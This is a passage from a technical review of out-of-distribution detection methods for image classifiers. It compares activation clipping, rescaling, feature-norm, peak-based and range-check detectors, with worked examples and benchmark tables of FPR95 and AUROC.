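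This agrees with the large benefit of clipping on ImageNet and its small or negative effect on CIFAR-10. But averages at each rank do not show how much the responses of individual images overlap, so even on ImageNet it is unclear from these averages whether a single unfamiliar photograph could be identified by its highest responses.

### Methods that leave high responses alone or raise them

If high responses themselves were the problem, methods that increase them should make detection worse. Djurisic and colleagues proposed a method, ASH (activation shaping), that does increase them. A version called ASH-S works on each image separately:

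1. Set the lowest 90% of the pooled responses to zero.
2. Divide the sum of the original responses by the sum of the surviving ones.
3. Multiply the survivors by the exponential of this ratio.

On the same ResNet-50 and four OOD sets as ReAct, ASH-S had an average FPR95 of 22.80%, compared with ReAct's 31.43%. ASH-B, which gives all the remaining responses the same value, had nearly the same average, 22.73%. Removing low responses without rescaling the others lowered the FPR95 only from 58.41% to 50.32%. DICE deletes the classifier weights that contribute little to the class scores, without clipping the responses, and had an FPR95 of 34.75%.

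The multiplication in ASH-S conflicts with ReAct less than it appears to, because it gives a smaller boost to images whose response is concentrated in a few channels. These images tend to get lower energy scores as a result. Suppose the responses to two images each add up to 100. The top tenth of the responses contributes 50 in one image, so the ratio of the total to that contribution is 2 and the multiplier is 7.4. In the other image it contributes 80, which gives a ratio of 1.25 and a multiplier of 3.5.

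SCALE, a later method, applies the same kind of multiplier to all responses and sets none to zero. Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026), in *Anti-Coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured its ratio on a ResNet-50 and found it visibly larger for ImageNet photographs than for five sets of unfamiliar images. SCALE comes closer than ReAct to treating high responses as a sign of an unfamiliar image, since a few dominant channels lower the ratio. But the ratio depends only on how high responses are relative to the image's other responses, so doubling every response leaves it unchanged.

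This sign of unfamiliarity does not hold for other training sets. The theory behind SCALE requires familiar images to have a higher ratio of mean response to spread than unfamiliar ones. Guglielmo and Masana found the opposite in three of the four main OpenOOD settings (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet). In those three, familiar images had more concentrated responses than unfamiliar ones for most choices of how many top responses to count.

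SCALE still achieved a higher AUROC than the plain energy score in every setting except CIFAR-10, so it helped in at least two settings where its theoretical condition failed. Guglielmo and Masana tuned the number of top responses for SCALE, and the tuned value may lie in the limited range where the required ordering holds. Alternatively, the method may work for a different reason.

### Raising low responses helps too

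Guglielmo and Masana's own method, Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), removes all information about how strong an image's responses are. They compute the average highest response over the training images, the average second-highest, and so on down to the lowest. They then replace a new image's highest response with the average highest, its second-highest with the average second-highest, and so on. If the averages are 2.0, 0.8 and 0.1, responses of 0.3, 6.0 and 0.5 become 0.1, 2.0 and 0.8. Every image ends up with the same set of values, and therefore the same feature norm, so images differ only in how their channels are ranked.

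Detection still improved, with the energy score's AUROC on the ImageNet ResNet-50 rising from 84.03% to 86.55%. The order of the channels must therefore carry much of the information that separates familiar from unfamiliar images, and the exact height of the peaks is not needed.

Guglielmo and Masana then split the method in two. One half only lowers responses that are above the reference value for their rank, and the other half only raises those that are below it. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in percentage points:

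| Training set | Lowering high values | Raising low values |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +1.53 | +0.13 |
| CIFAR-100 | +1.16 | +0.88 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | +1.01 | +1.86 |
| ImageNet | +2.01 | +2.17 |

Lowering high responses also improved detection on CIFAR-10, where the highest responses to unfamiliar images were already weaker than those to familiar ones. So better detection after lowering high responses does not show that unfamiliar images originally had higher responses.

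The energy scores in the same experiment point to a different mechanism from the one in Sun and colleagues' model. On ImageNet, lowering the high values reduced the average score by 0.99 for familiar images and 0.47 for unfamiliar ones, so the gap between the averages shrank from 4.85 to 4.31. Detection improved because the scores became less spread out. Their standard deviation fell from 4.38 to 3.29 for familiar images and from 2.48 to 1.96 for unfamiliar ones. A smaller gap can still mean fewer errors because a familiar image that scores far above the threshold can lose several points and still be classified as familiar.

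ReAct differs in using a single ceiling, and Sun and colleagues show that this widened the gap between the energy scores of ImageNet and plant images. Their explanation may be correct for ReAct, but the general benefit of limiting high responses does not depend on that explanation.

Methods based on typical sets also raise low responses and lower high ones. Zhu and colleagues move every value outside a channel's typical range (its mean plus or minus λ standard deviations) to the nearer limit. TSRE, a method by Gao and colleagues, uses a different λ for each channel, depending on how well the channel separates the classes and how active it is. It also shifts both limits, because a range symmetrical around the mean does not fit a channel whose values are skewed. Gao and colleagues report that TSRE detects unfamiliar images better than ReAct and two earlier typical-set methods on ImageNet and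 CIFAR-100.

### Networks with negative responses

Many newer networks have no ReLU before the final linear layer, so the values there can be negative. These include the convolutional networks ConvNeXt and EfficientNet, and vision transformers such as ViT and Swin. A transformer cuts the image into patches and combines information between them using attention, so its penultimate-layer values are not strictly filter responses.

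Guglielmo and Masana compared the editing methods on eight combinations of network and training set. They tuned the settings of ReAct, ASH-S and SCALE with separate OOD images, while RAS has no settings to tune. The average AUROCs were:

| Network and training set | Energy score | ReAct | ASH-S | SCALE | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 90.00% | 89.31% | 82.90% | 85.18% | 90.24% |
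| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.15% | 80.52% | 81.52% | 81.29% | 82.09% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet (200 classes) | 87.51% | 88.13% | 90.51% | 90.29% | 89.51% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 84.03% | 87.15% | 89.68% | 90.42% | 86.55% |
| EfficientNet-B0, ImageNet | 76.76% | 84.27% | 56.18% | 59.05% | 83.78% |
| ConvNeXt-T, ImageNet | 69.36% | 77.87% | 32.59% | 60.10% | 83.31% |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet | 59.36% | 80.85% | 26.86% | 65.22% | 84.86% |
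| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 72.35% | 79.12% | 22.68% | 68.64% | 81.48% |

ASH-S and SCALE were the strongest methods on the ImageNet ResNets, but ASH-S scored far below chance on the ConvNeXts and the ViT. On the ViT, reversing the sign of the ASH-S score would have given an AUROC of 77.32%, higher than that of the plain energy score.

The cause is the ratio of the sum of all responses to the sum of the top ones, which negative values can push below 1. Without negative values, the ratio is always at least 1. But if the responses are 4, 1, −2 and −2.5, and only the highest counts as a top response, the total is 0.5 and the ratio is 0.125, because the positive and negative values nearly cancel. Kim and colleagues observed that on ViT and Swin the ratio no longer separated familiar from unfamiliar images, and could even be larger for the unfamiliar ones. They use absolute values instead, which gives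 a total of 9.5 and a ratio of about 2.4 in this example.

With this correction, the ratio was again larger for familiar images on ViT-B/16, Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B. On two newer transformers, the ratios for familiar and unfamiliar images separated less clearly than before (DeiT3-B) or almost coincided (BEiTv2-B), although Kim and colleagues report better detection on both. Like RAS, this method can improve detection without the difference in responses that is supposed to explain the improvement.

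ReAct worked better on the newer networks because its ceiling does not depend on a ratio. In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) report results that show a collapse on vision transformers mainly for ASH, whose AUROC was 36.8% on ViT and 53.4% on Swin, although they describe response-editing methods as a group as collapsing. ReAct raised the AUROC of the energy score from 79.3% to 81.8% on ViT and from 84.0% to 86.7% on Swin. Its FPR95 on ViT, 57.7%, was the lowest of the 17 detectors they compared. On a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, however, ReAct lowered the AUROC from 77.2% to 75.9%.

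Yang and colleagues also plotted the activations of individual channels in the penultimate layer. In a convolutional network, out-of-distribution images produced isolated spikes above the threshold at which ReAct clips activations. In a vision transformer (ViT), the activations were symmetrical around zero and did not clearly separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution images.

Kim and colleagues did find a difference in such networks when they plotted all the values on a logarithmic scale, which makes rare values visible. Unfamiliar images had more extreme values, both positive and negative. The two observations are compatible if the extreme values are too rare to tell most individual unfamiliar images from familiar ones. A search for unusually high responses would also miss the extreme negative values.

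### The best rule depends on the unfamiliar images

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive editing rules from assumptions about the responses. Let Z be a response before editing, Z′ the same response after editing, and Y a label that says whether the image is OOD. They look for the rule that minimizes

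−D + α · ( I(Z; Z′) − β · I(Z′; Y) )

D measures how much the edited responses to familiar images differ from those to unfamiliar images. I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The part in brackets penalizes a rule for preserving details of the original response, except where they help tell the two groups apart. α sets the strength of the penalty, and β sets the strength of the exception.

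Mondal and colleagues assume that responses to familiar inputs follow a bell curve, and they try three distributions for responses to unfamiliar inputs. When α is large, the best rule for all three levels off at high values, much like ReAct's ceiling. When α is small, the rule can slope downwards, so a very high response counts for less than a moderately high one. If responses to unfamiliar inputs have heavier tails than a bell curve, the best rule also sets low values to zero, as ASH does.

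In all three cases, Mondal and colleagues assume that high values are relatively more common among unfamiliar images. The derivation therefore shows why a ceiling would help if that assumption held, but it does not test the assumption. They do report that real OOD sets resemble the distributions they assumed. For practical use, they propose a flexible curve with seven parameters, tuned on a validation set that includes OOD images.

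No fixed rule can be best for every set of unfamiliar images. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, analyse the effect of an edit by comparing pairs, each with one familiar and one unfamiliar image. An edit corrects a pair if the familiar image gets the higher score only afterwards, and spoils a pair if it had the higher score only before. Leaving ties aside,

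change in AUROC = share of corrected pairs − share of spoiled pairs

Suppose image A scores higher than image B before an edit but not afterwards. If A is the only familiar image and B the only unfamiliar one, the AUROC falls from 100% to 0%, or to 50% if the edited scores are equal. Any edit that changes the order of even two images in this way therefore reduces the AUROC for some combination of familiar and unfamiliar images. An edit that never changes the order in this way cannot improve the AUROC either.

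The proof assumes an artificial world of two images, so it does not show how often an edit does harm in practice. But the same edit can help on one realistic test set and do harm on another. With the CIFAR-10 network, RAS raised the AUROC by 2.73 points on Textures and 2.42 on Places, but lowered it by 2.97 on house numbers and 1.95 on handwritten digits. Wang and Xiao observed a similar reversal with a method that moves an image's penultimate-layer responses towards those of the training classes. With the same settings, it improved the AUROC on validation images but reduced it on the benchmark sets.

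## Measurements in which familiar images give the larger responses

Several research groups have measured filter responses directly, and most found that familiar images produce stronger responses. Their detectors accept images with strong filter responses and reject those with weak ones. Sun and colleagues' account of ReAct seems to imply that unfamiliar images produce the stronger responses. Differences in the statistics, layers and networks used explain much of this disagreement, but not all of it.

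### The highest and lowest outputs of each filter

In *CORES*, Tang, Hou and colleagues (2024) recorded the highest and lowest output of each filter in a late layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 images produced higher maximums and lower minimums than scene photographs from LSUN or house numbers from SVHN. The minimums are negative, so the outputs were recorded before the ReLU. Their explanation is that training fits the filters to familiar patterns, so these patterns produce more distinct outputs in both directions.

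Their detector, also called CORES, uses a positive threshold τ+ and a negative threshold τ−. For a group of filters, it computes four quantities:

- RM+ = the average over the filters of max(peak − τ+, 0)
- RM− = the average over the filters of max(τ− − trough, 0)
- RF+ = the share of filters whose peak is above τ+
- RF− = the share of filters whose trough is below τ−

The score for one layer is

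RM+^10 · RM−^10 · RF+ · RF−

Suppose τ+ is 2 and four filters have peaks of 5, 3, 1 and 0.5. The first two exceed the threshold by 3 and 1, so RM+ is 1 and RF+ is 0.5. The exponents give magnitude much more influence than frequency. A 10% increase in RM+ multiplies the score by about 2.6, while the same increase in RF+ multiplies it by 1.1. The score has no upper limit, so an abnormally high peak makes an image look more familiar.

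CORES uses only some of the filters. In the last convolutional layer, it picks the 20% with the largest weights for the highest-scoring class and the 20% with the largest weights for the lowest-scoring class. For a picture of a cat, the filters that count most towards "cat" should have high peaks, and those that count most towards the least likely class, perhaps "truck", should have deep troughs. CORES then works backwards, choosing the filters in each earlier layer by their connections to the ones already chosen. The final score is an average over four layers for CIFAR-10 and five for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

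Tang and colleagues report that this selection cut the FPR95 by about 55% on CIFAR-100. A strong response is therefore much more informative in filters connected to the predicted class than in an arbitrary filter.

The researchers chose the two thresholds that let the fewest images of random noise pass as familiar. This avoided tuning the detector on the test photographs. But photographs of unknown objects have edges and surfaces that noise lacks, so thresholds that reject noise may still let too many of these photographs pass.

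The table gives the FPR95 averaged over five OOD sets for the CIFAR networks and four for the ImageNet networks:

| Network and training set | Energy score | ReAct | FeatureNorm | CORES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 33.17% | 35.92% | 25.06% | 5.09% |
| DenseNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 26.87% | 25.53% | 16.04% | 6.03% |
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | 31.85% | 31.09% | 8.62% | 3.25% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 77.24% | 58.08% | 70.63% | 25.40% |
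| DenseNet-101, CIFAR-100 | 77.05% | 70.36% | 61.86% | 33.61% |
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-100 | 75.57% | 71.34% | 64.44% | 46.26% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 59.89% | 98.35% | 37.63% | 31.89% |
| SqueezeNet, ImageNet | 66.37% | 75.79% | 48.43% | 45.69% |

On the WideResNet for CIFAR-10, Tang and colleagues also tried versions with only two of the four quantities, including one without the peaks and one without the troughs. These versions had an FPR95 of 3.81% to 6.33%, so either peaks or troughs alone were enough to detect most of the unfamiliar images.

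In the first row, clipping makes the energy score worse. The figures for four of the five OOD sets match those of Yu and colleagues to the second decimal and appear to come from their paper, so this result is not fully independent of earlier work. On the fifth set, resized Tiny ImageNet pictures, clipping helped, lowering the FPR95 from 38.80% to 32.87%.

The two papers report very different results for ReAct on the WideResNet. On the four OOD sets they share, both report an average FPR95 of 31.7% for the energy score. With clipping, Yu and colleagues report 86.8% and Tang and colleagues 30.0%. Since the energy figures are identical, the difference probably comes from the choice of clipping ceiling. A single report that ReAct fails on a network is therefore weak evidence about the responses in that network.

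CORES loses most of its advantage on near-OOD images. When the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 was tested on CIFAR-100 images, CORES had an FPR95 of 47.39%, compared with 50.32% for the energy score and 76.17% for FeatureNorm. On ImageNet-O, whose photographs resemble ImageNet classes, CORES had an FPR95 of 72.20% with VGG-16 and 77.70% with SqueezeNet. Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis predicts this weakness.

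### Peaks at equal averages

Wan and colleagues examined each channel's peak and average responses together, just before the pooling step. In a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10 images had clearly higher peaks than Textures images with the same average. The researchers show this in a scatter plot of peak against average for one channel and report the same pattern in most of the others.

This claim is narrower than Tang and colleagues'. It says that familiar images concentrate a channel's response on a few positions, and it leaves open which images have the higher averages. The detector built on it computes

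score = the average over all channels of ( peak(k) / (h(k) + ε) )²

where h(k) is the pooled response and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a negligible ε, the map from the first section with a single spike of 9.8 would get 49² = 2,401, and the map with 1.5 everywhere would get 1.

Wan and colleagues set ε to 1, which is not small compared with typical pooled responses. The spiky map then scores (9.8 / 1.2)², or about 67, and the even map scores 0.36. This ε also makes the score depend on how strong the responses are overall, as well as how concentrated they are. If every response in the spiky map doubles, the ratio of peak to average stays the same, but the score rises from about 67 to 196.

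On its own, the score is about as good as the energy score or moderately better. The much lower error rates that Wan and colleagues put first come from combining it with another score:

combined score = (energy score)^w · (peak-to-average score)^(1 − w)

They also combine it with the energy scores from ReAct and ASH. The table gives FPR95 and AUROC:

| Network and training set | Energy score | Peak-to-average score alone | Best combination |
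|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 26.59% / 94.63% | 26.57% / 92.45% | 9.02% / 98.15% (with energy) |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 68.29% / 81.23% | 54.91% / 85.86% | 25.71% / 93.18% (with ReAct) |
| MobileNet-v2, ImageNet | 62.39% / 84.91% | 49.91% / 83.07% | 29.86% / 93.28% (with ASH) |

The two CIFAR rows use the weight w that did best in the researchers' comparison, apparently on the same test images, so the combined figures may slightly overstate performance. Neighbouring weights did almost as well, though. Because the combinations do so much better than either score alone, the two scores must often fail on different images.

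The pattern depends on depth. Wan and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 images with Places images at four points in the DenseNet. After the first convolution and at the end of the first group of layers, neither kind of image had consistently higher peaks when their averages were equal. The difference appeared in later layers and was clearest just before the final pooling. Wan and colleagues, like Sun and colleagues, attribute this to the simple features that early filters detect.

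Wan and colleagues also speculate about why the peak helps most on Textures, where adding it to the energy score on MobileNet-v2 lowered the FPR95 from 58.05% to 11.74%. A repetitive surface may cause weak responses all over a channel's map, while a familiar object causes a strong response in one small area. The two maps can then have the same average but different peaks.

### Using peaks and spread for classification

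If pooling discards useful information, a detector might improve by restoring it. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, tested this by changing the numbers that go into the final linear layer. One version replaces each channel's average with its peak. The other adds the standard deviation σ(k) over the channel's positions, multiplied by a constant γ:

h′(k) = h(k) + γ · σ(k)

The spiky example map has an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of about 1.39. With γ = 0.5, which Hassan and colleagues use for ResNet-50, the map's value becomes 0.89. With γ = 3, their setting for CIFAR networks, it becomes 4.36. The even map has a standard deviation of zero, so its value stays at 1.5. Adding the standard deviation therefore gives concentrated responses more influence, and a large γ can make a spiky channel count for more than an evenly active one.

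Hassan and colleagues compared a ResNet-50's activations on ImageNet photographs and on Textures, averaging each channel's mean, standard deviation and peak over the whole test set. All three were higher for the ImageNet photographs in most channels. The researchers say the same holds for other networks and datasets.

The measured gap between familiar and unfamiliar images was also larger for peaks than for means, but this is weak evidence that peaks separate the two groups better. If every peak were five times the corresponding mean, the gap would be five times as large for peaks, but the groups would overlap just as much.

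Their proof that larger gaps in the channels carry over to the class scores has a similar weakness. It requires each class's weights to add up to zero or more, and it assumes the gap grows by the same amount in every channel. Suppose a class has weights of 1 and −0.8 on two channels, and the gap grows by 0.1 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The weights add up to 0.2, as required, but the gap in the class score shrinks by 0.3 (0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3).

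The detection results are more informative. The table gives the average FPR95 for several networks, each with the scoring method that the researchers combined with DAVIS:

| Network and training set | Scoring method | Averages only | Averages plus spread | Peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | DICE | 30.92% | 13.49% | 10.46% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | DICE | 56.90% | 36.19% | 33.38% |
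| ResNet-50, ImageNet | SCALE | 24.76% | 22.80% | 25.12% |
| EfficientNet-B0, ImageNet | SCALE | 98.68% | 46.99% | 55.64% |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | nearest neighbours | 69.14% | 37.17% | 66.67% |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet | nearest neighbours | 67.21% | 39.43% | 80.67% |

The nearest-neighbour method measures an image's distance from the most similar training images, so a high value does not automatically make an image count as familiar. Using peaks improved detection greatly on CIFAR's small images, made almost no difference on the ImageNet ResNet-50 and worsened it on ConvNeXt-B. Adding the spread helped in every row. But on near-OOD images, the better of the two versions still had an FPR95 of 75.82% on ResNet-50, compared with 77.95% for the best earlier method.

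### One block apart

FeatureNorm summarizes a block of layers in one number, the average length of its channels' maps. Yu and colleagues found that its usefulness can vary between blocks. In the last block of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, unfamiliar images had large norms that were hard to distinguish from those of familiar images. In the block before it, unfamiliar images had clearly smaller norms than familiar images.

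Someone using the detector must therefore choose a block without seeing any unfamiliar images. Yu and colleagues make substitutes for these images by cutting each training image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, which destroys the object. For each block, they divide the original image's norm by the shuffled version's norm and average this ratio over the training images. The detector uses the block with the highest average ratio and treats images with a small norm there as unfamiliar.

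The procedure selected the second-to-last block for ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a WideResNet, the third-to-last for VGG-11, and the last for VGG-16 and MobileNetV3. The last block is therefore not unreliable in every network.

On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, FeatureNorm had an average FPR95 of 25.67% over six OOD sets, compared with 29.66% for the energy score. Its results varied widely between sets. It accepted 0.07% of cropped LSUN scenes and 7.13% of house numbers as familiar, but 62.54% of Places images, where the energy score accepted 43.67%. On ImageNet, FeatureNorm did better than the other methods on VGG-16 and MobileNetV3 but was ineffective on ResNet-50. Yu and colleagues attribute the failure on ResNet-50 to its block structure with batch normalization.

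They explain the differences on CIFAR-10 by the complexity of the images. House numbers and cropped scenes contain little detail, so the early layers respond weakly to them and the effect builds up through the network. Resized LSUN scenes contain more detail and are harder for FeatureNorm to reject. If this is correct, the norm partly measures how much detail an image has, and a familiar but plain picture, such as an aeroplane against a blue sky, might look unfamiliar. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that detailed but unfamiliar images can also look familiar, because FeatureNorm accepted 96.73% of the resized LSUN scenes on the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18.

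### Why familiar images have larger norms

Yu and colleagues argue that training lengthens the feature vectors, because longer vectors push the probability of the correct class closer to 100%, which lowers the training loss. This cannot be the full explanation. In *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) trained a network with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. This made its feature norms smaller overall, but familiar images still had clearly larger norms than unfamiliar ones.

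*T2FNorm* rescales every feature vector to a fixed length during training, so that the network cannot reduce its loss by lengthening the vectors. On new images, it scores the vectors without rescaling them. This training shortens the vectors for all images, but shortens them more for unfamiliar ones.

Park and colleagues propose that the norm is the confidence of a second classifier hidden in the network. Their norm is the sum of the absolute responses in a layer, which is simply the sum of the responses after a ReLU. The argument for a network without biases runs as follows:

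1. For a given image, each class score is a weighted sum of the responses a(1), a(2), … in a hidden layer. The weights depend on which later ReLUs are on.
2. Keep only the sign of each weight, so that every weight becomes +1 or −1. The resulting sums are the hidden classifier's scores.
3. Since responses after a ReLU are never negative, no choice of signs can produce a total above the plain sum of the responses. The score of a class reaches this maximum when its sign is +1 for every active filter.
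4. Training pushes the signs for the correct class towards this pattern, so the norm approaches the hidden classifier's top score.

Suppose the responses are 3, 0 and 1. A class with the signs +, − and + gets a hidden score of 4, which equals the norm, while a class with the signs −, + and + gets −2. In a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues found that both the mismatch between the signs and the gap between the norm and the hidden score shrank during training.

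The hidden classifier's low confidence on unfamiliar images implies small norms only if the signs match for those images too. Suppose an unfamiliar image produces two responses of 3, and two classes have the signs (+, −) and (−, +). Both hidden scores are 0, but the norm is 6. The theory therefore allows unfamiliar images to produce strong responses.

Park and colleagues also varied the labels used to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. When all images had the same label, training did not help the norm separate familiar from unfamiliar images. When the labels were random, the norm was larger for the training images, which the network had memorized, than for unfamiliar images, but this did not carry over to new CIFAR-10 images. The norm separated new CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar ones only when the labels grouped related images together.

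Their detector, the negative-aware norm, divides the sum of the responses by the number of channels that are not zero:

negative-aware norm = (sum of the responses) / (number of non-zero responses)

The division gives the average response of the active channels. On CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC from 92.40% to 94.90%. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 trained by a contrastive method that pulls images of the same class together, it raised the AUROC from 57.99% to 92.32%. The total response was thus of little use on ImageNet. Familiar images stood out because they activated fewer channels, but more strongly on average.

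### Small norms can fool a distance-based detector

Detectors that flag weak responses work better when unfamiliar images produce feature vectors with small norms, but the same small norms can hurt a detector that measures distance. One such detector, the Mahalanobis detector, computes the average feature vector of each training class and how vectors vary around these averages. It scores a new image by its distance from the nearest class average, measured relative to that variation, and rejects the image if the distance is too large.

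*Mahalanobis++* (2025) found a strong correlation between this score and the feature norm on SwinV2, a vision transformer. Gradually shrinking the feature vectors of unfamiliar images raised the false positive rate until, at about half the original length, the detector accepted all of these images.

As a simplified example, suppose every class average has a length of 10, the variation is the same in all directions, and the detector accepts any vector within a distance of 12 of a class average. An unfamiliar image has a vector at right angles to every class average. If the vector's length is 10, its distance from each average is √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1, and the detector rejects the image. If its length is 5, the distance is √(10² + 5²), or about 11.2, and the detector accepts the image even though the vector's direction is the same.

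*Mahalanobis++* rescales all feature vectors to the same length, which largely prevents images from escaping detection in this way. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* reports that such rescaling also greatly improves a detector that scores images by how common their feature vectors are, mainly for far-OOD images. Park and colleagues instead divide a distance by their negative-aware norm, so weak responses increase an image's distance. On ImageNet, this lowered the FPR95 of SSD, a relative of the Mahalanobis detector, from 42.92% to 27.51%.

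### How these findings fit with ReAct

ReAct caps each map's average, and a map can have a high average but a low peak. With a ceiling of 1, the spiky example map keeps its average of 0.2 despite its peak of 9.8, while the even map's average drops from 1.5 to 1.0. If unfamiliar images tend to produce even maps and familiar ones spiky maps, clipping high averages and rewarding high peaks should both help. Both do help on MobileNet-v2, where clipping gives an average FPR95 of 45.02%, the peak-to-average score alone gives 49.91%, and the two together give 31.49%.

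This does not explain the ResNet-50 results, because Hassan and colleagues found that the averages were also higher for familiar images in most channels. In the same study, clipping lowered the FPR95 on this network from 59.14% to 34.64%. These two findings are compatible if the very high averages occur in the remaining channels. In the earlier example, the familiar image has the higher response in 99 of the 100 channels, but a ceiling of 1 changes only the unfamiliar image, lowering the response in its last channel from 6.0 to 1.

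In Guglielmo and Masana's rankings for this network, unfamiliar images had the higher top responses, which supports this explanation. Hassan and colleagues' choice of Textures for their plot may also matter. In their runs, clipping lowered the FPR95 from 52.43% to 46.40% on Textures, but from 53.74% to 19.56% on plant photographs. A plot for the plant photographs might show more channels with higher averages for unfamiliar images.

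Dataset averages can also mislead about individual images. Suppose a channel has a pooled response of 10 to 5% of the familiar images and 0 to the rest, while its response to every unfamiliar image is 0.3. The familiar images then have the higher average, 0.5, even though 95% of them produce a lower response than any unfamiliar image. Error rates avoid this problem because a detector scores each image separately. The CORES results therefore support the link between strong responses in selected filters and familiar images better than the channel plots do.

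The training set also matters. On CIFAR-10, Guglielmo and Masana's rankings match Tang and colleagues' finding that familiar images produce the highest responses, and clipping helps little. On ImageNet, Tang and colleagues tested VGG-16 and SqueezeNet, two networks in which clipping made detection worse. They did not test ResNet-50, the network behind Sun and colleagues' main results, so what they found on ImageNet does not contradict the finding of abnormally high averages in ResNet-50.

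### Conflicts that remain

Results for the last block of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 conflict. Yu and colleagues report that familiar and unfamiliar images have similar norms there, but Park and colleagues separated the two with an AUROC of 92.40% using the sum of the responses in the last hidden layer. Yu and colleagues average the lengths of the channels' maps, while Park and colleagues add up the pooled responses. The two groups also used different OOD sets and trained their own networks. Computing both norms on the same network and images would show which difference is responsible.

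Park and colleagues also report that detection improves with depth, but they plot only the ends of the network's four stages (layers 5, 9, 13 and 17), so their comparison omits the second-to-last block, which Yu and colleagues prefer. Tang and colleagues' plot of peaks and troughs does not settle the question either, because they label it only "penultimate layer", which could mean the layer just before the classifier or an earlier one.

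It is also unclear whether an unfamiliar photograph's highest peak in the ImageNet ResNet-50 is usually above or below that of a familiar one. Hassan and colleagues' averages show that most channels have higher peaks for familiar images, at least compared with Textures, but the few channels with very high averages for unfamiliar images could also have very high peaks. Sorting the peaks within each image, as Guglielmo and Masana did with pooled responses, would answer the question.

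## Detectors that check responses against their training range

Unfamiliar images produce abnormally strong responses in some networks and abnormally weak ones in others. A detector that checks for only one of these, as CORES does, can therefore fail when the network or the images change. A range check covers both by recording the highest and lowest responses to the training images and flagging any new image whose response falls outside that range. Such detectors do well on clearly unfamiliar images. But few experiments count high and low alarms separately, so a range check can work well without showing that high responses reveal bad inputs.

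### A box for each class

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, built a monitor that runs alongside the classifier. For each class, they passed the correctly classified training images through the network and recorded each image's vector of activations in a late layer. They grouped these vectors into clusters and noted the lowest and highest value of each unit in each cluster. Each cluster's ranges form a box with one dimension per unit. The monitor accepts the network's prediction for a new image only if the image's vector lies inside one of the predicted class's boxes.

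Clustering makes the boxes tighter. If the training images of a class produce the vectors (0, 0) and (1, 1), a single box around them also contains (0, 1), a combination that never occurred. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) considers more flexible shapes but also uses boxes, partly because they take little memory to store and little computation to check.

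Henzinger and colleagues trained small networks on some of the classes in a dataset and treated the rest as unfamiliar. With five known and five unknown digits from MNIST, they had to enlarge the boxes by 9% to remove all false warnings. Monitoring several layers instead of one produced more warnings, most of them correct. For German traffic signs, with fewer than 1,000 training images per class, the ranges were still too narrow after training, so they widened them by 10%.

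The monitor treats responses above and below the training range alike. After a ReLU, many of the lower limits are probably zero, because a single training image that leaves a unit inactive sets that unit's lower limit to zero. For those units, only a high response can trigger a warning. Henzinger and colleagues do not report how many warnings came from high responses and how many from low ones.

### Many filters, many chances of a false alarm

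The last hidden layers of their two networks had only 40 and 84 units. With the 2,048 channels of a ResNet-50, false alarms become a serious problem. If each filter exceeds its limit on a share q of normal images, and the filters are independent, then

share of normal images with at least one alarm = 1 − (1 − q)^2048

With q = 0.1%, this is about 87%. To keep the rate at 5%, q must be about 0.0025%, or one image in 40,000. Such a limit is hard to estimate because, with CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, it would depend on the one or two highest values of each filter.

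Even with the highest training value as each filter's limit, normal images would often exceed at least one limit. If a new image comes from the same source as n training images, it has a 1 in n + 1 chance of producing the highest value of them all. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, so with separate ranges for each class, a normal image exceeds a given filter's maximum about 0.08% of the time. With 2,048 independent filters, about 80% of normal images would exceed at least one maximum.

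Real filters are correlated, since several may respond to fur or to the same kind of edge. Correlation concentrates the alarms in fewer images, although the average is still about two per image at q = 0.1%. If the 2,048 filters formed 128 independent groups of 16 that always exceeded their limits together, only 12% of normal images would trigger any alarms. If all the filters exceeded their limits together, only 0.1% would.

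With the limit of 0.0025% per filter, the alarm rate is at most about 5%, however the filters are correlated, because the rate for the whole image cannot exceed the sum of the filters' rates. But when the filters are strongly correlated, the rate falls far below 5% (to about 0.3% with the groups of 16), so the limit is stricter than necessary and the detector misses more bad inputs. Requiring at least six alarms at once can leave too many false alarms when filters are correlated. It reduces the rate from 87% to about 2% for independent filters, but the rate stays at 12% with the groups of 16. A safer method is to widen all the ranges until only 5% of a fresh set of normal images trigger an alarm, which accounts for the correlations without measuring them.

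### Coverage in software testing

Software testers have used the same limits for a different purpose. They want test images that push a network into unusual states, in the hope of exposing its faults. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed measuring how much of this unusual territory a test set reaches. Their "strong neuron activation coverage" is the share of neurons whose training maximum at least one test image exceeds. "Neuron boundary coverage" also counts neurons that fall below their training minimum. (In convolutional layers, a neuron here appears to be a whole channel, since their total of 16,168 for the network VGG-19 only works out that way.)

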